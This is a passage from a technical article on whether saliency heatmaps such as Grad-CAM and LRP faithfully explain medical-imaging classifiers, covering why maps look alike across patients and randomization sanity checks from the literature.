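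Most of these 22 people were also in the training data, because the researchers held out only a fifth of their subjects, including about five people with dementia. The model classified 88% of the people with dementia correctly in this analysis but about half in cross-validation, which tests a model only on people it was not trained on.

Li and colleagues did find a difference between the groups, as the maps were comparatively weak inside the brain in people with normal cognition. However, they computed each map for the class the model had predicted, so they compared maps of the dementia score in one group with maps of the normal score in the other. If they divided each map by its own maximum, as is usual, weak colour inside the brain also means only that the highest value was elsewhere. They warn against reading the maps as direct evidence of shrinkage in a particular place.

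Deenadayalan and colleagues show an average map for each of their four stages of Alzheimer's disease. These are attention maps, not Grad-CAM maps, and they show weights that the network computes for every image as part of its prediction. All four averages concentrate in bands around the ventricles and low in the middle of the brain. An attention map stays the same whichever class one asks about. Its 64 weights are all positive and add up to 1, so it cannot show evidence against a class or how strong the evidence is. The maps may also be specific to one unusual training run, since even the same random seed did not reproduce the headline accuracy in the stability test.

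Heatmaps can look alike for two classes as well as for two patients. In the husky and flute example above, from Rudin's 2019 paper against explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions, the maps for the two classes highlight the dog's face in almost the same way. A sensible map for the right class is therefore weak evidence if nobody has looked at the map for a wrong one, though one photograph cannot show how often the two look alike.

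In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) measured how similar Alzheimer's heatmaps were across repeated training runs of one network, not across patients. They averaged the maps from each run and measured the distance between the averages. According to the review *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), this distance was about ten times smaller for gradient times input, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation than for occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn. A small distance between two averages does not show that the patients within either average have similar maps, and Grad-CAM was not one of the four methods.

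### Aligned anatomy and coarse grids

Heatmaps look alike partly because the scans look alike. Molinski and colleagues shifted and stretched each scan to match a template, a step called registration. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) notes that registration puts each brain region in roughly the same place in every image. After registration, a filter that responds to the edges of the ventricles will produce high values in the same cells of its activation map for nearly everyone, healthy or not.

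Scans can be very similar even when researchers don't register them. Deenadayalan and colleagues shrank their MRI slices to 32×32 pixels and compared each of the 960 test slices with the training slices using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two pictures that differ only in overall brightness. Every test slice had a similarity of at least 0.95 with some training slice, and 91% reached at least 0.99. The researchers point out that neighbouring slices from one person may be in both the training and test sets, and any two bright ovals on a black background would score fairly high. Still, a heatmap with 8×8 cells shows positions even more coarsely than these thumbnails.

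Tumours can grow in many places, so a heatmap that highlights the tumour has to change from patient to patient. The 2020 review describes a study of brain tumour grading in which Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation were most active over the tumour in correctly graded cases, with some activity over the surrounding ventricles. Alzheimer's disease and lack of oxygen affect much the same structures in everyone, so the red area should move less between patients.

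The small number of cells also limits how much maps can differ. *ConvNeXt–KAN* (Islam, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) sorts MRI slices into four stages of dementia. Its images have 224×224 pixels and its heatmaps have 7×7 cells, so each cell covers a block of 32×32 pixels. Two small abnormalities at opposite ends of one block can produce the same red patch.

Islam and colleagues report that the maps concentrated on the brain's outer rim rather than on the background or the skull, which they say is expected of a model that uses disease-relevant anatomy. But the maps have so few cells that many other models would probably produce the same pattern. If the brain fills 5×5 cells, 16 of those 25 cells lie on its edge, so a peak at a random place in the brain would fall on the rim 64% of the time. The published examples cover only two of the four stages, and the researchers left tests of faithfulness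 to later work. On images from another collection, the model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 61.6%, and it recognised 11% of mild cases instead of 99%, even though its maps on the first collection had looked plausible.

Broad maps overlap more than narrow ones, even when their peaks are in different places. Deenadayalan and colleagues measured how widely attention was spread in one slice from each stage. Their entropy values ranged from 3.04 to 3.92, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 21 to 50 of the map's 64 cells. Enlarging such a map to the size of the scan smooths it further.

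### Channel weights that are the same for every patient

Grad-CAM recomputes its channel weights for each image, so one might expect the weights to reflect what is special about a patient. In the CAM networks described earlier, which pass the average of each activation map to one linear layer, they are the same for everyone. With the layer's weights $w_k^c$ and a bias $b^c$, a constant that the layer adds whatever the image contains, the class score is

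$$y^c=b^c+\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}$$

Raising one response $A^k_{ij}$ by 1 raises the channel's average by $1/Z$, and therefore the score by $w_k^c/Z$. This slope is the same at every position, so averaging over the positions doesn't change it:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{1}{Z}\cdot Z\cdot\frac{w_k^c}{Z}=\frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

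The right-hand side contains only the trained weight and the number of positions, so it is the same for every patient. For a given class, Grad-CAM therefore combines every patient's activation maps using the same weights. Two patients' heatmaps can differ only if their activation maps differ, and aligned anatomy makes those maps similar.

The values of the map before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones, $M^c_{ij}=\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k_{ij}$, add up to the score minus the bias:

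$$\sum_i\sum_j M^c_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{w_k^c}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}=y^c-b^c$$

At this stage, the map includes everything in the image that raised or lowered the score. It leaves out only the bias, because the bias has no position in the image.

The standard DenseNet121 ends in this way, but it normalizes the responses and applies a ReLU just before the averaging. The derivation holds exactly if the software uses the activation maps from after this ReLU. If it uses earlier maps, the slope is zero wherever the ReLU blocks a response, so a channel's weight also depends on how many of its positions the ReLU lets through. Some other networks have an additional layer of ReLU units between the averages and the class score. The channel weights then depend on which of these units are active, but patients whose images activate the same units still share the same weights.

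Score-CAM, which Islam and colleagues used alongside Grad-CAM, measures each channel's weight separately for each image. It keeps the parts of the image where the channel responds, masks the rest, and records how the class score changes. Islam and colleagues did this for the 24 most active channels. The weights can vary between patients, but Score-CAM still multiplies them by the same coarse activation maps that Grad-CAM uses.

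### Three patients with one heatmap

The two remaining causes are the last steps of the usual display, which set negative values to zero and divide each map by its largest value. These steps can hide differences between patients' maps.

Suppose a network predicts a disease from two channels with 2×2 positions each. Channel 1 might respond to a dense shadow and channel 2 to a sign of an old, healed infection. The linear layer has weights of 8 and −4 and a bias of −6, so the channel weights are $8/4=2$ and $-4/4=-1$. The network converts its score $y$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-y})$. Any value not listed in the table is zero.

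| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, top left | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Channel 2, bottom right | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Map at top left | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Map at bottom right | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Sum of the map | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Score (sum minus 6) | 2 | −4 | −6 |
| Probability of disease | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Displayed map, top left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Displayed map, bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

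All three patients get the same heatmap, with a red patch at the top left, though the model predicts that A probably has the disease and the other two almost certainly do not. B scored low because the shadow was faint, but dividing each heatmap by its largest value hides this. C has a shadow as dense as A's but also strong evidence against the disease, which Grad-CAM removes from the heatmap by setting negative values to zero.

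If the user asks for an explanation of "healthy" instead, the channel weights become −2 and 1, because this network's healthy score is the disease score with its sign reversed. C's map is now red at the bottom right, where the evidence against the disease is. The maps for A and B are blank, since neither image contains anything that counts towards "healthy". The model still gives B a 98% probability of being healthy because, with the bias, even an image with no responses gets a disease probability of only 0.002. B's faint shadow raises this only to 0.02.

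Many programs compute the heatmap for whichever class the model predicts. A would then have a red patch at the top left, B a blank map, and C a red patch at the bottom right, so the same model and patients would produce three different heatmaps. A claim that heatmaps do or don't look alike is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the class. Molinski and colleagues say their maps show the regions most important for the model's prediction, but they don't say which class score they used to compute them.

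Their network also has separate scores for "damage" and "no damage", which complicates the comparison, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose the example network had a disease score with weights of 8 and −4, as before, and a healthy score with weights of 0 and 0. Adding 10 to all four weights would give 18 and 6 for disease and 10 and 10 for healthy. This would not change the difference between the scores for any patient, so every probability would stay the same. But A's disease map and A's healthy map would both be red at the top left.

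Rudin's two maps could have arisen in a similar way. If the dog's face is the only part of the photograph that strongly activates the last filters, any class with mostly positive weights for those filters gets a patch over the face. The score for "transverse flute" may be far lower than the score for "Siberian husky", but rescaling makes the patches look equally red. One solution is to explain the difference between the two scores. In the example, the channel weights for this difference are $(18-10)/4=2$ and $(6-10)/4=-1$, which gives the original maps again.

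### Maps with a common scale

Heatmaps can differ between patients even when their anatomy is aligned. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used 969 MRI scans from 193 people with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy people, all registered to one reference brain. Their network classified 88% of the test scans correctly. They report that the heatmaps varied greatly between patients and showed very little evidence for the disease in healthy people.

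They did not use Grad-CAM. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with a class score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the units $i$ that fed into it:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\left((1+\beta)\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}}-\beta\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}}\right)R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}^{+}$ and $z_{ij}^{-}$ are the positive and negative inputs from $i$ to $j$, and $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are their sums over all $i$. Böhle and colleagues mostly set $\beta$ to 0, which keeps only the positive inputs. A unit with a share of 6 and positive inputs of 1 and 2 would pass back 2 to the first input and 4 to the second. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the map adds up to the class score.

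Their maps were comparable because they explained the Alzheimer's score for everyone, including people the model classified as healthy, and put all the maps on the same scale. For patients A and B, this would show that B's evidence is weaker. It might not reveal C's evidence against the disease, because LRP with $\beta=0$ produces no negative values.

The maps of healthy people are faint partly because of arithmetic. If a map's values add up to the Alzheimer's score, a low score means a low total. A doctor then learns nothing from the overall brightness beyond the score, and any further information comes from the location of the bright areas. The variation between patients is therefore the more interesting finding, although Böhle and colleagues caution that the maps are sensitive to the model and to the method's settings.

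The choice of method also matters. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reports that LRP maps separated the classes better than guided backpropagation maps in an Alzheimer's study on the same collection of scans.

Böhle and colleagues also calculated what they call relevance gain, the importance of a brain region in one patient divided by its importance in the average healthy person. This helps separate what is unusual about the patient from the pattern that everyone shares. Researchers have also used an average as a baseline for chest X-rays, comparing heatmaps with the average of radiologists' outlines.

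### When the model really does use the same region

A model may have good reasons to use the same region for every patient. Doctors do this when they assess brain damage after a cardiac arrest. They measure the density of grey and white matter in up to 16 small regions and calculate the ratio between the two densities. Molinski and colleagues cite several studies in which a ratio below a cut-off between 1.16 and 1.22 strongly predicted a poor outcome. An automated version of the test uses two structures on each side of the brain. A perfect heatmap of this procedure would be identical for every patient, whatever their ratio, because the ratio is always measured in the same places.

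Molinski and colleagues' network may work in a similar way. The basal ganglia and the sulci are sensible places both to look for damage and to confirm its absence. Similar maps for true positives and true negatives would then be faithful, and they would help a developer understand the model. They still would not show a doctor why the model classified this patient's brain as damaged, because the evidence is in the tissue's density, not its location.

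The maps did help the researchers develop the networks. At first, the researchers removed only the skull bone from the scans, which left the scalp and other tissue outside the brain visible. Heatmaps from these scans highlighted many areas outside the brain, and the researchers suspected that swelling under the skin, a possible sign of heart failure, was influencing the predictions. They switched to software that extracts the brain alone, and the networks performed better.

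In the three-patient example, the similarity between A and B is innocent. The model used the top left for both and found different amounts of evidence there. The similarity between A and C is misleading, because C's result also depended on the bottom right. The displayed disease maps cannot distinguish these situations, but a few further calculations can:

| Check | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
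|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value of the disease map, unscaled | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Map for "healthy" | Blank | Blank | Red at bottom right |
| Probability of disease without the top-left response | 0.002 | 0.002 | Below 0.000001 |
| Probability of disease without the bottom-right response | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The unscaled map distinguishes patient A from B but not from C, while the map for the rival class distinguishes A from C but not from B. Removing the responses one at a time distinguishes all three patients. It also shows that C would have had the same result as A without the evidence at the bottom right.

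Unscaled maps are only comparable if the software computes them from the class score. Some programs use the probability $p$ instead, which multiplies every slope by $p(1-p)$. Take a fourth patient with a response of 8 in channel 1 at the top left and a disease probability of 0.99995. The largest value in this patient's map would be about 0.0007, compared with 0.035 for B, so the patient most likely to have the disease would have the fainter map. Islam and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability, which they say keeps slopes from vanishing when the probability is close to 1. But the logarithm multiplies the slopes by $1-p$, which is also close to zero in that case. Rescaling hides the problem in a single displayed map, but the problem still affects any comparison of unscaled values between patients.

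Removing a region is harder in a real scan than in the example, because something has to take its place. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* describes a swap test that uses registration to partly solve this problem. The researchers exchanged patches between a patient's brain scan and a reference scan chosen according to the model's prediction. Suppose two patients have the same red patch over the basal ganglia, but the model predicts damage in only one of them. If exchanging that patch between their scans reverses both predictions, the model used the same region to make opposite predictions. If the predictions stay the same, the deciding evidence was probably somewhere else, although a visible seam around the patch could also affect the result, as it can in other removal tests.

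Developers can also measure how much the maps vary between patients. They could generate all the maps for the same class, keep the negative values, and compute Spearman's rank correlation for many pairs of patients. They could then compare pairs with the same prediction to pairs with opposite predictions. If the average correlation is 0.9 for both kinds of pair, a reader can infer little from a map's pattern about which result the patient got. SSIM is less suitable because it gives high scores to pairs of mostly black heatmaps.

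## Tests that scramble the model or its training labels

Unlike a comparison between patients, a randomization test keeps the image fixed and changes the model. A researcher computes a heatmap from a trained network, destroys some or all of what the network learned, computes the heatmap again and measures how much it changed. If the network can no longer recognise anything but the heatmap looks the same, the heatmap did not depend on what the network had learned.

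Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that networks with random weights produced explanations visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. Their full study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, expanded the experiments and found large differences between methods.

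### Scrambling the weights

The largest network in Adebayo and colleagues' main experiments was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. They also trained small convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). A multilayer perceptron has no filters and connects every unit to every unit in the next layer. On new digits, the convolutional networks reached 99.2% accuracy and the perceptrons 98.7%, so both had learned much that scrambling could destroy.

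The researchers scrambled the weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they replaced the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers and made a new heatmap. They then repeated this for each layer down until the network had no learned weights left, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In independent randomization, they scrambled one layer and left the others as trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer alone.

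If a saliency method depends on the model's weights, scrambling them should change its output substantially. For example, replacing the weights of the earlier model $3a+b$ with −2 and 5 changes its plain gradient from 3 and 1 to −2 and 5.

For real networks, Adebayo and colleagues compared each new map with the original using Spearman's rank correlation, computed on both signed and absolute values. For photographs, they also used SSIM and a measure based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which mainly compares outlines. The HOG measure divides each map into blocks, counts the directions in which brightness changes within each block, and correlates the counts for the two maps.

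The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the networks' layers, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change in any of the networks, however many layers they scrambled. The fine lines that Guided Grad-CAM takes from guided backpropagation evidently dominated its maps.

In a medical example in the appendix, Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray and made guided backpropagation maps of one X-ray before and after scrambling all the network's weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor could not learn from such a map how the trained model had estimated the age, because a network never trained on X-rays would have produced nearly the same map.

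Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network. The maps also stayed similar to the originals when measured by SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers scrambled the top layers. The maps still marked the same pixels as important, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class had become random.

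Grad-CAM passed, but Adebayo and colleagues report that its maps, though changed, stayed about as similar to the originals by SSIM as those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and more similar than those of the other methods. This similarity may be due more to SSIM, which favours mostly black heatmaps, than to Grad-CAM. For example, if two heatmaps each colour a different quarter of the picture, the half that is black in both is enough for an SSIM of about 0.5.

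To check how their measures rate unrelated maps, the researchers compared the maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average similarity was close to zero on every measure. They ran this check on the grainy maps of the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but not on the smooth, mostly blank maps of Grad-CAM. Comparing Grad-CAM maps of unrelated photographs would show how much similarity to expect by default.

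### Why the object stays visible

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) explains the mixed result for gradient times input. Scrambling the weights turns the gradient into something close to random noise. The method then multiplies this noise by the image, and an image multiplied by one set of random numbers looks much like the same image multiplied by another.

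The effect is strongest for pictures with a black background. If a digit's pixels all have a value of 1 and the background pixels are 0, every background pixel gets a score of exactly zero, whatever the gradient is. When the pixels are ranked by absolute score, the background pixels all tie for last place, below every digit pixel. This is true of both maps, even if their gradients have nothing in common.

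To calculate the correlation, let the ranks run from 0 to 1 and give tied pixels their average rank. The average ranks of the digit and the background differ by ½ in each map, which gives the two maps a shared variance of $p(1-p)/4$. The order within the digit is random and adds a variance of $p^3/12$ to each map, which they do not share. For a picture with many pixels, the rank correlation of absolute values is therefore

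$$\rho_{\text{abs}}=\frac{p(1-p)/4}{p(1-p)/4+p^3/12}=\frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p)+p^2}$$

If the digit covers a fifth of the picture, the correlation between absolute values is 0.98. The signed correlation is 0, because a random gradient is as likely to reverse a pixel's sign as to keep it. So two maps from unrelated gradients can look almost identical if the software displays absolute values. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same problem, because it also multiplies by the pixel's value. The effect is weaker in photographs, where few pixels are exactly black, but it still appears in the junco example.

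### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks places where brightness changes sharply. In its simplest form, it subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of the next pixel. A row of pixels with brightness values 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 has differences of 0, 0.8 and 0, so the tool marks an edge in the middle. It uses no model and no training data.

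Adebayo and colleagues compared the output of an edge detector with heatmaps of three photographs and found it strikingly similar to some of them. By their measurements, the most similar heatmaps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which were also the methods whose heatmaps barely changed when the model's weights were scrambled. They also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, and the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as for the full photograph.

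The comparison with an edge detector weakens the case for judging heatmaps by whether they look right. An edge detector doesn't use the model, but it marks the edges of a bird, which a viewer expects to matter. In a chest X-ray, it would mark the ribs, the outline of the heart and the border of any dense shadow, and a doctor looking for pneumonia might take the marked shadow as a sign that the model had found it. A method whose heatmaps look like an edge detector's output may still depend on the model, since a network may use edges.

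### Shuffling the labels

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7, and trained networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Neural networks can do this by memorising the pictures, but on new pictures these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared these networks' heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels, using the same new pictures for both.

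A medical version of the label test would be to train a model on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. As Adebayo and colleagues point out, if the explanations were the same as for a model trained on the correct diagnoses, they could not have explained anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

| Method | After scrambling the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
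| Grad-CAM | Changed, but SSIM stayed high | Changed, with more disconnected areas |
| Integrated Gradients and gradient times input | Object still visible, signs scrambled | Object still visible, signs changed |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Changed visibly, but still looked plausible |

Guided backpropagation did better on the label test than on the weight test, because its maps changed when the network was trained on shuffled labels. But those maps still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so someone who saw only the map from that network might well have accepted it.

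The evidence from this test is more limited, covering only small networks and tiny pictures. Grad-CAM needs convolutional layers, so its result comes only from the small convolutional networks. It is also unclear what a faithful map should look like here. A network that memorises pictures of digits may tell them apart by their strokes, so a map that highlights the strokes could be correct for both networks.

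### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise this last problem about the weight test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. If an untrained network responds to the digit at all, faithful maps of the untrained and trained networks may both highlight it. The maps then look alike because of the picture, so their similarity is not evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, because its photographs often show a single object in the centre.

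They describe the problem in terms of causes. The task affects which model the researcher trains and also which images the researcher uses for the test, so it confounds the effect of the model on the map. Their remedy is to average over tasks. Let $S(x;M)$ be the map of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ the model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ the untrained model. The effect of training on the map is

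$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\cdot P(T=t\mid X=x)$$

The 2018 test corresponds to using only ordinary tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones, designed so that a trained network has to ignore part of what an untrained network responds to:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell the damaged digits from the intact ones.
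- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the addition, and another had to name the digit.
- They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always that of the object from a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso but not baboon. Their network, a ResNet18, reached an accuracy of about 77%.

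In these tasks, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave different maps for trained and untrained networks, and the trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object. For the espresso and the baboon, the untrained networks' maps had positive values over both photographs, while the trained network's map had them only over the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that guided backpropagation's earlier failure may have been an artefact of the tasks, and that the test may be too weak to choose between the two methods, since both now pass.

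They present example maps without similarity scores, and they did not test Grad-CAM or repeat the label test. The maps do show that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. But the pictures used in the 2018 test cannot alone explain its result, because the plain gradient changed on the same pictures where guided backpropagation did not.

The average over tasks also does not measure whether the map depends on the model for the task at hand, which is what a doctor needs to know. If the ordinary digit task and the task with damaged digits are equally common, the formula gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3 for an intact digit. A method that depends on the model only in the second task then has an effect above zero and passes.

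Yona and Greenfeld's objection may apply to some medical images and not others. Finding a small tumour in a large scan resembles the redesigned tasks, because most of the scan is irrelevant to the answer. In the bone-age X-ray, the skeleton is the main thing in the picture, so their objection may partly explain why the two maps looked the same. It therefore makes sense to run the test on the model and images in question, as researchers have since done with chest X-rays.

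Another dispute concerns how software displays maps. In *A Note about*, a reply to the workshop paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) show Integrated Gradients maps of MNIST digits as they scramble one layer after another. Below each map they print the sum of its raw scores, which approximates the digit's class score minus that of a black image. The usual display omits this sum. If the sum were 12 for the trained network and 0.05 after scrambling, the raw map would fade almost to nothing, but the usual rescaling would make both maps look equally strong.

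Adebayo and colleagues rescale their maps. They acknowledge that this ignores the property that the scores add up, but argue that it makes no difference to how people perceive the pictures. The raw scores of Integrated Gradients may contain information about the model that is lost in rescaling, but a doctor normally sees the rescaled picture. Rank correlations do not depend on scale, so the objection does not affect those results.

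Scrambling layers from the top down also causes problems, as *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues. One difficulty with Grad-CAM is that the lower layers still work as trained in the first steps of a cascade, so the activation maps are unchanged and only the channel weights differ. Suppose every channel responds ten times as strongly over a bird's head as over the grass. The weighted sum over the head is then ten times the sum over the grass, whatever the weights are. After scrambling, the head is either still much hotter than the grass or, if the sums are negative, both are blank. Some of the similarity between the heatmaps before and after scrambling therefore comes from the design of the test. Independent randomization partly avoids this, because in some runs it scrambles only a lower layer.

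A low similarity doesn't show that a method is good either, so the test can't rank the methods that pass. A program could ignore the image and colour the pixels at random, using the network's weights to seed its random number generator. Any change to the weights would then produce a completely different map. The program would have a similarity of about zero and beat every real method, although its maps would be useless.

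### Changing a method so that it passes

Gupta and Arora tried to repair gradient times input. They noticed that in maps of a handwritten 3, the 3 was visible whichever digit the map was supposed to explain. Many pixels counted in favour of several digits at once. Their competitive version computes a map for every class. In the map for "3", it keeps a positive pixel only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative pixel only if no other class gives it a lower one.

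Suppose a pixel scores 0.4 for "3", 0.6 for "5" and 0.1 for "7". The map for "3" leaves the pixel out because it raises the score for "5" more than the score for "3". This brings the map closer to the contrastive explanations that doctors may want.

In a scrambled network, no class has an advantage, so with $k$ classes a pixel survives the competition with a probability of about $1/k$. That is 10% for ten digits and 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When Gupta and Arora scrambled any one layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the map became almost blank, while the ordinary gradient times input map still looked like the image.

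The new method passes, but largely because the competition removes nearly every pixel from the map when the classes are random. A blank map at least lets the viewer see that something is wrong. But passing the test does not show that the pixels left in a trained network's map are the ones the network relied on. Any method could pass in a similar way by blanking the map whenever the model's confidence was low.

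### SplitLRP, a recent failure

New methods continue to fail. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, report a clear case among their own. They rewrite a trained network as the difference between two networks that have no negative weights. The rewriting relies on the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)=\max(a,b)-b$$

For $a=5$ and $b=2$, both sides are 3, and for $a=2$ and $b=5$, both are 0. The pair gives the same predictions as the original network, and Zimmermann and Loho apply existing saliency methods to it. SplitLRP applies layer-wise relevance propagation to the pair, and SplitCAM applies LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each response by its own slope instead of averaging the slopes over a channel.

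For the randomization test, they used VGG16 and replaced the weights of its last three layers, which turn the activation maps into class scores, with random noise. They averaged the similarity between the maps before and after over a test set of photographs:

| Method | HOG | Spearman, signed | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
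| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitCAM (six versions) | 0.724 to 0.804 | 0.096 to 0.729 | 0.148 to 0.319 |
| LayerCAM (two layers) | 0.542 to 0.688 | 0.114 to 0.123 | 0.417 to 0.475 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Plain gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |

SplitLRP ranked the pixels in almost exactly the same order before and after scrambling. So did deconvolution, an older method from which guided backpropagation developed. Explaining a different class also changes the weights used in the last layer, so SplitLRP maps for two classes of the same photograph would probably look alike too. Zimmermann and Loho attribute this insensitivity to the missing negative weights. Without them, nothing cancels out as the calculation passes back through the layers, the values become enormous, and changes in the last few layers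 hardly affect the result. The test did not scramble the lower layers, so SplitLRP may still depend on those.

Only SSIM registered a change, and it may reflect nothing more than the overall strength of the maps. Multiplying every value in a map by 0.4 leaves the order of the pixels and the directions of the edges as they were, so Spearman's correlation and HOG stay at 1. Ignoring its two small constants, the SSIM between the two maps falls to

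$$\left(\frac{2\cdot0.4}{1+0.4^2}\right)^2\approx0.48$$

The two maps would look identical after the usual rescaling. By SSIM alone, SplitLRP would even have seemed to depend on the model more than Integrated Gradients does.

The choice of measure also matters for the methods that did better. SplitCAM and Zimmermann and Loho's third method, SplitGrad, had substantially lower SSIM than all the existing methods they tested. Zimmermann and Loho write that similarities were substantially lower across measures, particularly on SSIM and Spearman's correlation. But one version of SplitCAM had a Spearman correlation of 0.729, compared with 0.102 for Integrated Gradients, and every version had a higher HOG similarity than any existing method except deconvolution.

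One version of SplitLRP put its hottest pixel on the object in 87% of the test photographs, compared with 68% for the better of two versions of ordinary LRP and 46% for a random map. The same version had a Spearman correlation of 0.999 in the randomization test. A map can therefore find the right object reliably while being almost unaffected by the layers that classify it.

Their results also give some support to guided backpropagation. When they replaced the fifth of the pixels each method ranked highest, the class score dropped faster for guided backpropagation than for Integrated Gradients (2.30 and 1.85 on their scale). The comparison is not quite fair, because they had chosen the best layer for guided backpropagation but not for Integrated Gradients. Still, a method that fails a randomization test may mark pixels that matter to the model, for example because networks generally use the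 edges of objects. The map then happens to be right about those pixels, but the method would also have marked them for a model that did not use them.

### What a pass or a failure supports

Adebayo and colleagues describe a failure as an invariance, meaning that the map stays the same when the model changes. Whether an invariance matters depends on the task. A map that doesn't depend on the model's weights may still reflect the network's architecture, and it may help a viewer see the outlines in an image. But it can't help a developer find a fault in a trained model, because it would look the same with or without the fault. For the same reason, a doctor can't use it to learn why the model gave a particular patient a high score.

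When a method fails one of these tests, the result applies only to that method and to the network and kind of image tested. The evidence against guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM is strong for ordinary photographs, but it does not count against Grad-CAM.

Passing such a test shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. In the earlier example, all three patients had the same Grad-CAM map for the disease, with a red patch at the top left, although the model gave only patient A a high probability. Swapping the two weights of the model's last layer would make the map blank for patients A and B and move the red patch to the bottom right for patient C. Grad-CAM would pass the test because all three maps would change, but the trained model's maps would still not show why A's result differed from the others.

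*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that when a heatmap looks wrong, the fault may lie with either the model or the explanation. Both may be faulty even when the heatmap looks right, for instance if the model relies on something irrelevant and the saliency method misses it. A randomization test can expose a method that ignores the model, but it cannot establish whether a method that responds to the model explains it correctly. The review sorts existing measures into 41 groups, and one earlier collection it lists treats randomization as a separate property from faithfulness.

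*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. In the eighth item, it recommends that authors report the result of at least one of the two tests, which it describes as necessary but not sufficient. If a method is largely insensitive to the model's weights, it recommends against using that method alone to support strong claims about the model's reasoning. Another item covers whether the software took absolute values, rescaled the map or smoothed it before display. Readers need this information to judge the dispute about Integrated Gradients.

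The same publication's table of published evidence also shows why a pass or fail is not enough. It gives Integrated Gradients and gradient times input a tick for both tests, with the 2018 study as the source. That study found that the signs in their maps changed while the object stayed visible, so the tick is right for signed values but misleading for maps of absolute values. Authors who follow the checklist would need to state which layers they scrambled, which measure they used and whether they kept the signs. For Grad-CAM, they should also report how similar the maps of unrelated images are, because an SSIM of 0.5 after scrambling means little if the maps of two unrelated images score the same.

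## What the mathematics shows about the maps

A randomization test can show that a heatmap barely depends on the trained model, but not why. For simple networks, mathematical analysis can explain the reason. Similar calculations show faults in Grad-CAM, even though it passed the randomization tests.

### Why a random filter produces a map of edges

Adebayo and colleagues analyse a very small convolutional network. It slides one 3×3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU to the responses and adds them all up to get the score, a step called sum pooling. Let $x_{ij}$ be a pixel, $w_{kl}$ the filter's weights, with $k$ and $l$ running from −1 to 1, and $z_{ij}$ a response before the ReLU:

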